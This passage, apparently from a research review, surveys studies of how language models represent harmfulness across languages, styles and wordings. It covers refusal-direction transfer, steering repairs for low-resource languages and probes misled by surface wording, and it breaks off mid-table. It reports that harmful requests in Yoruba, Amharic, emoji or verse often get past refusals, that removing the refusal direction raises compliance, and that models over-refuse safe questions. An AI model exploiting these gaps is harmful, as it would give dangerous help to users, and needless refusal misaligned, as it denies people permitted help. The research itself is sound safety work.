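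Rewriting a request as a poem is more likely than translating it to change what is asked. If the meaning changes, even a model that represented meaning perfectly would produce a different activation. A poem may also hint at its point through metaphor, so the model has to infer the meaning. Yang and colleagues found a related problem with harmful requests written in emoji. Under their safety method, which reads harm from the semantic bottleneck, 3% of these requests succeeded when the emoji closely matched the text version, but 11% succeeded when the model had to infer the meaning.

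Another difficulty is that style is partly a matter of meaning. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT using words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "sick". They listed the 100 features that most favoured the slang sense in each of three languages: English, Hebrew and Russian. Ten features appeared on all three lists at layer 20, and nine at layer 9. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average number of shared features was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. Adding the ten features' average direction made the model write less formally in six languages that weren't used to find them, including Japanese and Amharic.

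The model's representation of informality is thus partly independent of language. This is a problem for a shared harm signal only if the directions for style and harm overlap. Kialy and colleagues argue that strictly separating register from meaning is "conceptually ill-posed", because people express informality partly through what they choose to say and feel. A threatening or playful tone can likewise be evidence of what a writer intends, so even a good harmfulness signal might respond to tone.

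Acevedo and colleagues' results on grammar also suggest that form and meaning are partly separable, though how separable depends partly on the measure. Sentences with the same grammatical structure but unrelated meanings had similar activations at every depth, and removing the translation average barely changed this. Removing the direction for grammatical structure made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. But it also raised the success rate on a simpler test, finding a sentence's paraphrase among its three closest matches, from 85% to 90%.

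The analogy may also fail near the output. A model that answers a Swahili question in Swahili has to return to that language in its last layers, but a model can answer a poem in prose. In *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), the neurons that best distinguished literary styles were in the later layers, peaking at layer 18, with few before layer 16. This would make sense if the model prepares its output style late, although Kialy and colleagues found features for informality as early as layer 9. If the late fall in similarity comes from preparing the output, it should be smaller when the model answers both a poem and its prose version in prose than when it answers the poem in verse.

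## The view that models recognise harm in any language but fail to act on it

If models process languages in a partly shared space of meaning, they may also represent harm in a shared way. A model that answers a dangerous request in Swahili could then contain the same signal of harm as in English, but too weak to trigger a refusal. This calibration account of failures in low-resource languages predicts that the harmfulness score still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in those languages, and that raising the score restores refusal. If this account is right, developers could close much of the gap in refusals between languages without teaching the model anything new about harm.

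### One refusal direction for many languages

This view starts from evidence that models use the same refusal mechanism across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PolyRefuse from the English prompts used by Arditi and colleagues. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the prompts into 13 other languages, with 572 harmful test prompts in each. They then machine-translated the models' answers back into English and used a classifier, WildGuard, to label each one as a refusal or compliance.

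Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful prompts in English, 7.9% to 29.2% in Korean, and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful prompts in it, and Yoruba clearly did not meet that definition.

They then computed a refusal direction from English prompts alone and tested it in all 14 languages. Removing it raised compliance substantially in every language. English might have been a special case because it dominates the training data, so they repeated the test with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Each worked about as well as the English one, with compliance near or above 90% across the safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B complied with none of the harmful prompts in most languages, and its compliance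 in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel, which explains why a direction from one language worked in others.

Models share a refusal direction across languages but refuse less often outside English, which Wang and colleagues attribute to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, the silhouette score for the two groups was 0.50 in English, but 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Yoruba does not fit this explanation. Its score was 0.32, higher than German's, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless one. Another possible reason is that the silhouette score depends on distances in the whole activation space, while refusal may depend on only a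 small part of it.

In the models' internal representations, the harmful prompts they answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones they refused. When Wang and colleagues shifted the answered prompts towards the refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them. This fits the calibration account, but the middle position could also reflect uncertainty about whether the prompts were harmful.

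### Scores that rank well but sit too low

Aziz and colleagues dispute the weak-separation explanation. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and seven medium-resource languages each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

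| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

In low-resource languages, the models still refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones on average, so some information about harm affected their behaviour. Qwen was an exception, refusing harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates in Yoruba (43.5% and 39.8%) and Amharic (4.4% and 5.4%).

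The exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 replies and more often mislabelled non-refusals as refusals than the reverse. It found that Gemma failed to refuse 33.4% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, whereas WildGuard had put the figure at 56.6%. The fall in refusals from high-resource to low-resource languages is much too large to be explained by such errors.

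Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the pooled activations of the ten high-resource languages, using the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal the most. They then used it to score the prompts in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance in all of them. Several had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate, as the calibration account predicts.

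Harmful prompts also scored lower on average in low-resource languages in all three models. To test whether this shift could explain the missing refusals, Aziz and colleagues added the direction in increasing amounts. Refusal of harmful prompts recovered in low-resource languages, but in Qwen it peaked at a larger amount than in high-resource languages. That makes sense if the prompts start further from the level that triggers refusal.

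Neither result is enough to establish this view on its own. Adding this kind of direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the recovery shows that the later layers respond to the signal, not that the model had recognised the harm. The evidence for recognition is the AUROC, but the study's harmless prompts come from Alpaca and differ from the harmful ones in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Some of those differences would survive translation, so the AUROC could partly reflect them. Balani and Panda therefore retested the claim with matched benign prompts.

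One result from matched prompts supports the calibration account. *Minionese* replaced the harmful phrases in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the prompt's structure and length. Probes still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource languages, even in some languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell to near chance in the late layers. Each probe was trained on the language it was tested on, so these results do not show that a direction learnt from English would find the same signal.

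### Repairing refusal with a few examples

If scores in a new language are only shifted, a few labelled prompts should be enough to find the right threshold. Aziz and colleagues kept the high-resource direction and chose a threshold for each low-resource language by maximising F1 on a handful of examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags.

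Using one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones from the target language to move the threshold on the existing harm direction often improved classification on new prompts. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually gave worse results. New directions improved with more data, but with only a few examples, the direction from high-resource languages was a better estimate than one computed from the target language.

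Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier that uses ten coordinates instead of one score, which together span the separate harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages. With the same calibration examples, this classifier beat a random direction at every sample size in all three models, so a suitable threshold alone cannot explain its accuracy.

Recalibration in one language often carried over to others. When the classifier's training data included one low-resource language, its average F1 in Gemma was 0.912 on new prompts in that language and 0.908 in the other low-resource languages, so these languages may need similar corrections. In Llama, the corresponding scores were 0.804 and 0.628, so the corrections differ more there.

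The full repair acts while the model is running. If the classifier flags a prompt, the method adds the high-resource harmfulness direction at one layer, and otherwise it removes the direction to avoid needless refusals. The amount added is

λ = upper quartile of harmful scores − lower quartile of harmless scores

with both quartiles taken from high-resource prompts. Suppose they are 5 and −1, so λ is 6. A harmful Swahili prompt with a score of 0 would then move to 6, well inside the range where the model refuses harmful English prompts.

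Aziz and colleagues measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. The table gives the averages over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | No repair | Repair using high-resource data only | Repair with 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
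| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while the rate for harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. This method's selectivity was 54.5, compared with 33.6 for CAST and 6.8 for AdaSteer, two earlier steering methods given the same data.

Llama did worse with the high-resource threshold than with no repair. If the threshold is too high, the method classifies many harmful prompts as harmless and removes the direction from them, which makes refusal even less likely. Using target-language examples more than reversed this loss, as we would expect if the threshold had caused it.

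The failures that remain are harder to explain by calibration alone. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that still got through, so a better classifier could fix most of them. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that got through and the method had pushed them along the direction, but the model answered them anyway. These prompts made up a quarter of all harmful prompts in Qwen and about the same share in Llama. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts in Qwen, but 52% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. For such prompts, a score that would normally go with refusal in English does not lead to refusal, so the model fails the use grade as well as the threshold grade.

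Aziz and colleagues report that the repair preserved the models' general abilities, as measured by Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages. Qwen scored 26.2% in Amharic before and after the repair, and Gemma went from 23.1% to 23.2%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so these scores had little room to fall. They also make it unclear how much of an Amharic request the two models understand.

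The repair gave similar results on harmful prompts from IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, which include locally specific harms such as those involving religious and ethnic tensions. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. The method therefore does not depend on machine-translated AdvBench prompts. However, IndoSafety has no matched harmless prompts, so Aziz and colleagues again had to use those from PolyRefuse to measure classification accuracy.

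### Detecting harm at the layer that languages share

Aziz and colleagues chose their layer by its effect on refusal. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) used no data on harm and chose theirs by how similarly it represents sentences and their translations. Their U-Score for a layer is the average similarity between English sentences and their translations, minus the background similarity between unrelated sentences, which Wu and colleagues also subtracted. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the score over 53 natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. Yang and colleagues chose the layer for their safety training in a similar way.

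Verma and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt at that layer and trained a small neural network to predict from the average whether the prompt was harmful. They trained it on 2,800 English examples and their translations into half of the languages. The classifier, OmniGuard, averaged 86% accuracy across the natural languages. On benchmarks translated into languages it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 82%, against 75% for PolyGuard, a separate safety model they had fine-tuned on the same training languages.

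Many of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. OmniGuard's accuracy was 77% and 75% on two translated collections that mix toxic and harmless text. These scores better reflect how well it separates the two, though both collections test for toxic language more than dangerous requests.

The comparison between layers is the most direct evidence on the idea of a shared space. On four toxicity datasets, classifiers averaged 64.4% accuracy at layer 10, 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. Of these layers, harm was easiest to detect at layer 57, where translations were most alike. Four layers are too few to show that layer 57 is the best, but the results fit the rise and fall across layers that other researchers found for meaning in general.

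OmniGuard also tended to do better in languages that Llama understood better, as measured by how accurately Llama judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In some languages, though, OmniGuard detected harm fairly well while Llama's judgements of the reviews were close to guessing. Llama may hold information about meaning in those languages that it can't use in its answers, which would support the calibration account. Or OmniGuard may recognise harmful prompts there by something other than their meaning, such as familiar words or names. Verma and colleagues did not test whether Llama itself uses the information their classifier relies on.

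### Where the shared signal weakens

The case for a shared signal is strongest for languages that the model has learnt well. Kompella and Mahajan also conclude that low refusal rates do not come from a failure to detect harm, but they studied Indian languages in a model built for those languages, and most low-resource languages have no such model.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study, so Ivanova repeated their procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without intervention, the model answered most harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik, but only about a quarter in Belarusian. Ivanova tested the English direction in these languages, and also computed a direction from each of them and tested it in the others.

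The Belarusian direction behaved much like the English one, with a large effect on refusal in most of the languages, including English. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no effect on refusal in Bashkir or Tajik, where compliance was already high. Ivanova concludes that transfer is "graded rather than binary" and that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably control refusal anywhere. However, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 72%, so it must overlap with whatever controls refusal there.

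The weak directions may be partly due to the procedure, which discards harmful prompts that the model leans towards answering. In a language where the model answers nearly everything, few good examples may remain. Aziz and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their direction only from high-resource languages. The choice of layer may also matter. Ivanova took all the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. Similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. A study that uses one fixed layer could miss a signal that appears earlier or later in some languages.

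Other results from Ivanova favour Wang and colleagues' explanation. The silhouette score, which measures the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. Separation and refusal fell almost together, and Yoruba was not an anomaly as it had been in the smaller models. These results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of related languages, but is not natively fluent in Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik.

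Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then wrote localised versions, with phrasing and references natural to their own communities. For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, and calculated how much of the English difference this reproduced:

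retained share = (English difference · target-language difference) / (English difference · English difference)

If the English difference is (3, 4) and the Hausa one is (2, −1), the retained share is (6 − 4) / 25, or 8%. It would be 100% if the two differences were identical.

At layer 16, the retained share was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. In several cases it was negative, such as −7% for Swahili in Mistral. Oppong and colleagues interpret this as a routing failure, in which models encode the harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusal. They point to a fluent Swahili reply from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, which suggests the model had understood the request.

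The measurements do not establish that models recognise harm in any language but fail to act on it. They compare the target language only with the English direction, so a low share could mean that the model represents harm in another direction or barely represents it. The native speakers also reported that models understood several languages poorly, with replies that repeated the prompt, switched language or broke down into corrupted text. Such replies are not refusals, but they also do not show that the model recognised the harm and ignored it. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the way tokenizers split Amharic may have distorted the activations.

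The localised prompts offer a small test of wording within a language. The harmful-minus-safe differences for literal and localised prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, which suggests the change in phrasing mattered little. However, both differences subtract the same average for safe prompts, which can make them look alike even if the wording has some effect.

Oppong and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who studied Amharic and Swahili in models from two of the same families. A negative retained share means that the average harmful prompt scores below the average safe one along the English direction, and changing the threshold cannot correct that order. Depth is unlikely to explain the conflict in Qwen, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16.

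The two studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues took their harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions. A direction that partly captures differences in topic and phrasing between AdvBench and Alpaca would separate those two collections well in Swahili but fail on prompts without such differences.

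## The view that probes mostly read surface wording

A probe that separates translated AdvBench prompts from translated Alpaca prompts may be detecting AdvBench's style rather than harmfulness. If so, the high AUROCs behind the calibration account are weak evidence that models represent harmfulness in Swahili or Amharic.

If a probe mostly reads surface wording, it should miss harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing and flag harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data. A program that only counts words should also do about as well as the probe on the original data.

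### New collections and cleaned prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran all of these tests in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training collections. They then took probes trained on Alpaca and one harmful collection and tested them on two other harmful collections.

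| Harmful prompts used in training | HarmBench prompts detected | AdvBench prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Larger models did not do consistently better. Detection rates near zero are worse than guessing, so these probes had learnt something that led them to classify the new prompts as harmless. Phrasing is a likely cause, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions.

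The next test used a naive Bayes classifier, which judges a text by how often its words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy on the familiar collections ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%. Words and short phrases were therefore enough to classify most of these texts correctly, though this does not show that the probes used them.

To test what the probes relied on, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts from four collections with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length. Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts to remove instruction patterns left over from the originals, most of the false positives disappeared. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data, where the correct label for both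 cleaned and rephrased prompts is "harmless".

| Model | Collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

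Individual words mattered too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use alarming words for harmless purposes. Changing the type of classifier did not help with the cleaned prompts.

These results are strong evidence that the usual training data produce a poor detector, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. None of the harmless training prompts had the form of the harmful ones, so the probes could separate the two by form alone. The study also reports only which side of the threshold each prompt fell on. The originals may still have scored higher than their cleaned versions, in which case the probes would have failed the threshold grade but passed the ranking grade.

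Wang, Wei and colleagues themselves think the models understand harm but the probes don't use that understanding. When they asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly. However, the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, the kind of data that classifiers based on word counts also handle well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

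### Grammar and the refusal direction

A forum post describing an experiment on nine models makes the stronger claim that the refusal direction mainly tracks grammatical register, meaning whether a text is a command or a statement. The forum's moderators rejected the post for insufficient quality and for relying on a language model, so it is weak evidence.

The experiment used 80 short texts covering all four combinations of harmful or neutral content and command or statement form. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, grammar's effect on the score averaged 0.64 and content's averaged 0.08. Even a direction computed only from harmful and neutral commands responded far more to grammar (0.61) than to content (0.006).

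The main direction in this experiment came from short phrases typical of refusals and acceptances, not from harmful and harmless requests, so it may differ from the one Arditi and colleagues found. Statements also don't ask for anything, so changing the grammar changed the text's purpose as well as its form. The post gives a reason to hold grammar constant when comparing harmful and harmless prompts, but it does not show that published harmfulness directions measure grammar.

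### Similar wording in ten languages

Balani and Panda applied the criticism about wording to the evidence from low-resource languages, using matched prompts from *XSTest*. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote this collection to find models that refuse harmless requests because of how they sound. It contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones, which they made by minimally editing the safe ones, for example by changing the process to a person.

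Chat models can be sensitive to such words too. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe the 200 contrast prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". Those are the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The experiment labels 200 prompts as harmful and 250 as harmless, which matches XSTest, so the error appears to be only in the description.

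They trained one probe on English prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca and another on English prompts from XSTest. They then machine-translated both sets into nine languages and tested each probe on translations of its training prompts. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model.

| Language | Qwen, unrelated benign | Qwen, matched benign | Aya, unrelated benign | Aya, matched benign |
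|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
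| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the probe transferred almost perfectly to every language when the benign prompts were unrelated to the harmful ones. With matched benign prompts, it still worked in French and Spanish but lost much of its accuracy in Telugu and Swahili. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance. The unrelated prompts were easier partly because of their length. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.688 on them and 0.534 on the matched prompts from XSTest.

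Poor translation could explain the losses, but languages with nearly the same score in Balani and Panda's back-translation test had very different losses. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but the AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Mandarin and Swahili both scored about 62, with losses of 0.035 and 0.204. Across the nine languages, lower scores went with larger losses, but the correlation was not statistically significant without Amharic, which had by far the worst score.

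Tokenisation is harder to rule out. For each word of the English original, Qwen's tokenizer produces about one token in Mandarin but more than eight in Telugu, so the model has to assemble Telugu meanings from many small pieces. After Balani and Panda controlled for translation scores, the correlation between a language's resource level and its loss was about 0.70 in both models. When they also controlled for tokens per word, it fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya and was no longer significant in either. Tokens per word alone correlated significantly with the loss in Aya but not in Qwen, and the correlation was not significant in either model after they controlled for translation scores and resource level. Hindi needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic in Qwen, yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of scarce training data and tokenisation.

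### What failed transfer leaves open

The English results count against the broadest form of the surface view. A probe trained on XSTest separated new safe and unsafe questions with an AUROC of 0.997, even though both kinds use the same alarming words. The same probe worked nearly as well in French. These models therefore encode a difference between safe and unsafe questions, and much of it carries over between languages.

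The low scores in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic do not prove that the information is missing. Balani and Panda never trained a probe in the target languages, and they read every language at the layer that worked best in English, so the models might represent the distinction along a different direction or at a different layer. *Minionese* trained separate probes for each language on matched prompts and found a clear signal in all but the lowest-resource languages.

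XSTest is also unusually hard to translate. Many of its safe questions depend on an idiom or a word with two meanings, such as killing time. If the software translates such a phrase word for word, the result may be nonsense or a threat in the new language, and the "safe" label may no longer fit. Translating it word for word back into English would restore the original phrase, so a high translation score doesn't rule this out. Speakers of each language would need to check whether the labels still fit.

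The two conditions used different harmful prompts as well as different harmless ones, which also complicates the comparison. XSTest's unsafe questions may be harder to recognise as harmful in translation than AdvBench's instructions. A cleaner comparison would keep the harmful prompts fixed and replace only the harmless ones.

Even with these doubts, high AUROCs measured against unrelated benign prompts cannot establish that a model recognises harm in Amharic. A model could detect that a request concerns weapons or violence without understanding enough to tell it from a harmless request on the same subject. That would explain both Aziz and colleagues' good results and Balani and Panda's poor ones, and it would fit Qwen's near-chance score on multiple-choice questions in Amharic.

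### Same topic, different request

Balani and Panda trained a new probe for each set of prompts, so they did not test whether a direction learnt from AdvBench and Alpaca relies on surface cues. Schwarz did test this, and the AUROC of such a direction fell from at least 0.996 on a broad test to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs in English. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one. The harmless request in each pair asks for help with legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation.

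On three other sets, with 380 pairs in total, the AUROC fell by between 0.165 and 0.344. Two of the five models were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, but the AUROC also fell in the unmodified models.

Balani and Panda cite a lower range for the matched pairs, 0.590 to 0.690, from an earlier version of Schwarz's paper, which tested three model families on 163 pairs. The newer results still support their argument, but the losses on the main set are smaller.

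Schwarz's broad test compared XSTest's safe questions with harmful instructions from AdvBench. Schwarz's thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of those safe questions but most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of the same XSTest questions. These questions are easy to separate from AdvBench's instructions but much harder to separate from unsafe questions with nearly the same words, so the difficulty of the test depends on which harmful prompts they are compared with.

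### Separating words from meaning

To see how much of the direction's performance came from wording, Schwarz trained classifiers on word and character counts and compared them with classifiers trained on activations. The table gives the AUROC for the 70 pairs. The first three rows cover methods trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Input and method | Training data | AUROC on the 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|
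| Word or character counts | Unrelated prompts | 0.535–0.567 |
| Activations, difference of averages | Unrelated prompts | 0.701–0.860 |
| Activations, logistic regression | Unrelated prompts | 0.799–0.893 |
| Activations, difference adjusted for variation within groups | 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 0.945–0.974 |
| Word or character counts | Matched pairs | 0.954–0.955 |
| Activations, several classifiers | Matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 |

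When both were trained on unrelated prompts, the word counts fell almost to chance, but the harmfulness direction still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones. If the direction measured only wording, it should have done as badly as the word counts, so it must have picked up something they missed, though that could include topic or tone as well as harm.

Training on matched pairs restored nearly all of the separation in the three models Schwarz tested this way, so the information was in the activations and the usual direction had missed much of it. However, a classifier using word counts reached an AUROC of about 0.95 after the same training, so the pairs still contained wording that gave away the label. An automated judge also found similar phrasing in only about 72% of the pairs, which suggests the matching was imperfect. In a separate analysis, predictions from activations added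 nothing measurable to predictions from the text.

The method in the fourth row of the table avoids part of this problem because it was trained without labels from the matched pairs. It was trained instead on a broader collection of harmful and harmless requests, and it discounted directions along which requests with the same label vary, much as linear discriminant analysis does. It ranked the harmful request higher in all 70 pairs. With thresholds from the broader collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests but still flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. The training data, the layer and the way of averaging tokens all differed from the main experiment, so it is unclear which change helped most.

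Tsatsos (2026) made a similar comparison with XSTest in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos held out each safe type of question from training together with its unsafe counterparts, so the probe could not learn which uses of a particular alarming word were harmful. Across four model families, probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These probes therefore used information beyond the wording, but they also responded to the appearance of harm.

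### Adding a classification question

How well a probe generalises also depends on its training data and on what the model is doing when the researcher records the activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections of ordinary and malicious prompts and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.98 for the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 0.81 for those in HarmBench. In *False Sense of Security*, probes on a model from the same family caught at most 42% of the malicious prompts in either collection. The figures are not directly comparable, because David and Fomin measured ranking rather than accuracy at a fixed cut-off and trained their probes on many more collections. They still suggest that narrow training data and poorly placed cut-offs caused much of the earlier failure.

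David and Fomin then followed each prompt with a short instruction to classify it, and took the model's activation at the end of that instruction. The instruction was the same for every prompt, so it carried no information about the label. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, over nine collections with malicious prompts.

| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
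|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +1.29 | +0.07 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +3.23 | +0.59 |
| A request to classify it with meaningless labels | +3.61 | +2.71 | +1.18 |

Meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones, so the improvement did not come from mentioning maliciousness. But at a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the real labels helped more. In Llama, the detection rate was about 28 percentage points higher with them than with meaningless labels. The gains in Qwen were small, perhaps because its probes already did well without the addition.

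In Gemma, the directions from ordinary to malicious prompts differed greatly between collections, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. After the model processed a classification request of a few tokens, the average rose to 0.90, so directions that had looked specific to each collection became nearly parallel.

The experiment does not establish that the shared direction represents harm, and David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that it does. The harmless prompts came mostly from ordinary conversations, and malicious prompts from different collections may share phrasing. Repeating the test with matched benign prompts would show whether the classification request brings out a representation of harm or of the typical style of malicious prompts.

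### Training on pairs

Researchers usually address surface cues by training on pairs of prompts that share those cues but differ in harm. *AASE* (2026), a framework for monitoring models through their activations, trains this way to separate safety signals from topic and style. It reports an AUROC of 1.00 for Gemma-2-9B, but a perfect score is informative only if the harmless test prompts closely resemble the harmful ones.

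Matched pairs control only for the cues they hold constant. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that harmless examples matched for position in a conversation did little to reduce false alarms caused by formatting. These largely disappeared only after training on harmless text with the same formatting. A probe trained on matched pairs in plain prose could similarly ignore topic but still flag harmless requests because of some feature of verse. Preventing this would require training on harmful and harmless pairs in verse as well.

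## The view that recognition and refusal are separate signals

Aziz and colleagues attribute missed refusals to a single signal being too weak. But in low-resource languages, the models still answered some harmful prompts after the repair had raised that signal. This could happen if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate signals, and the refusal signal can fail while the recognition signal is intact. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing activations at two tokens.

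### Two tokens, two groupings

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, and later researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused much less when the template tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore measured activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, both of which can draw on the entire instruction.

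They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and the harmless ones it answered formed the other. For the remaining two groups, they calculated

position = similarity to the refused harmful cluster − similarity to the answered harmless cluster

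| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
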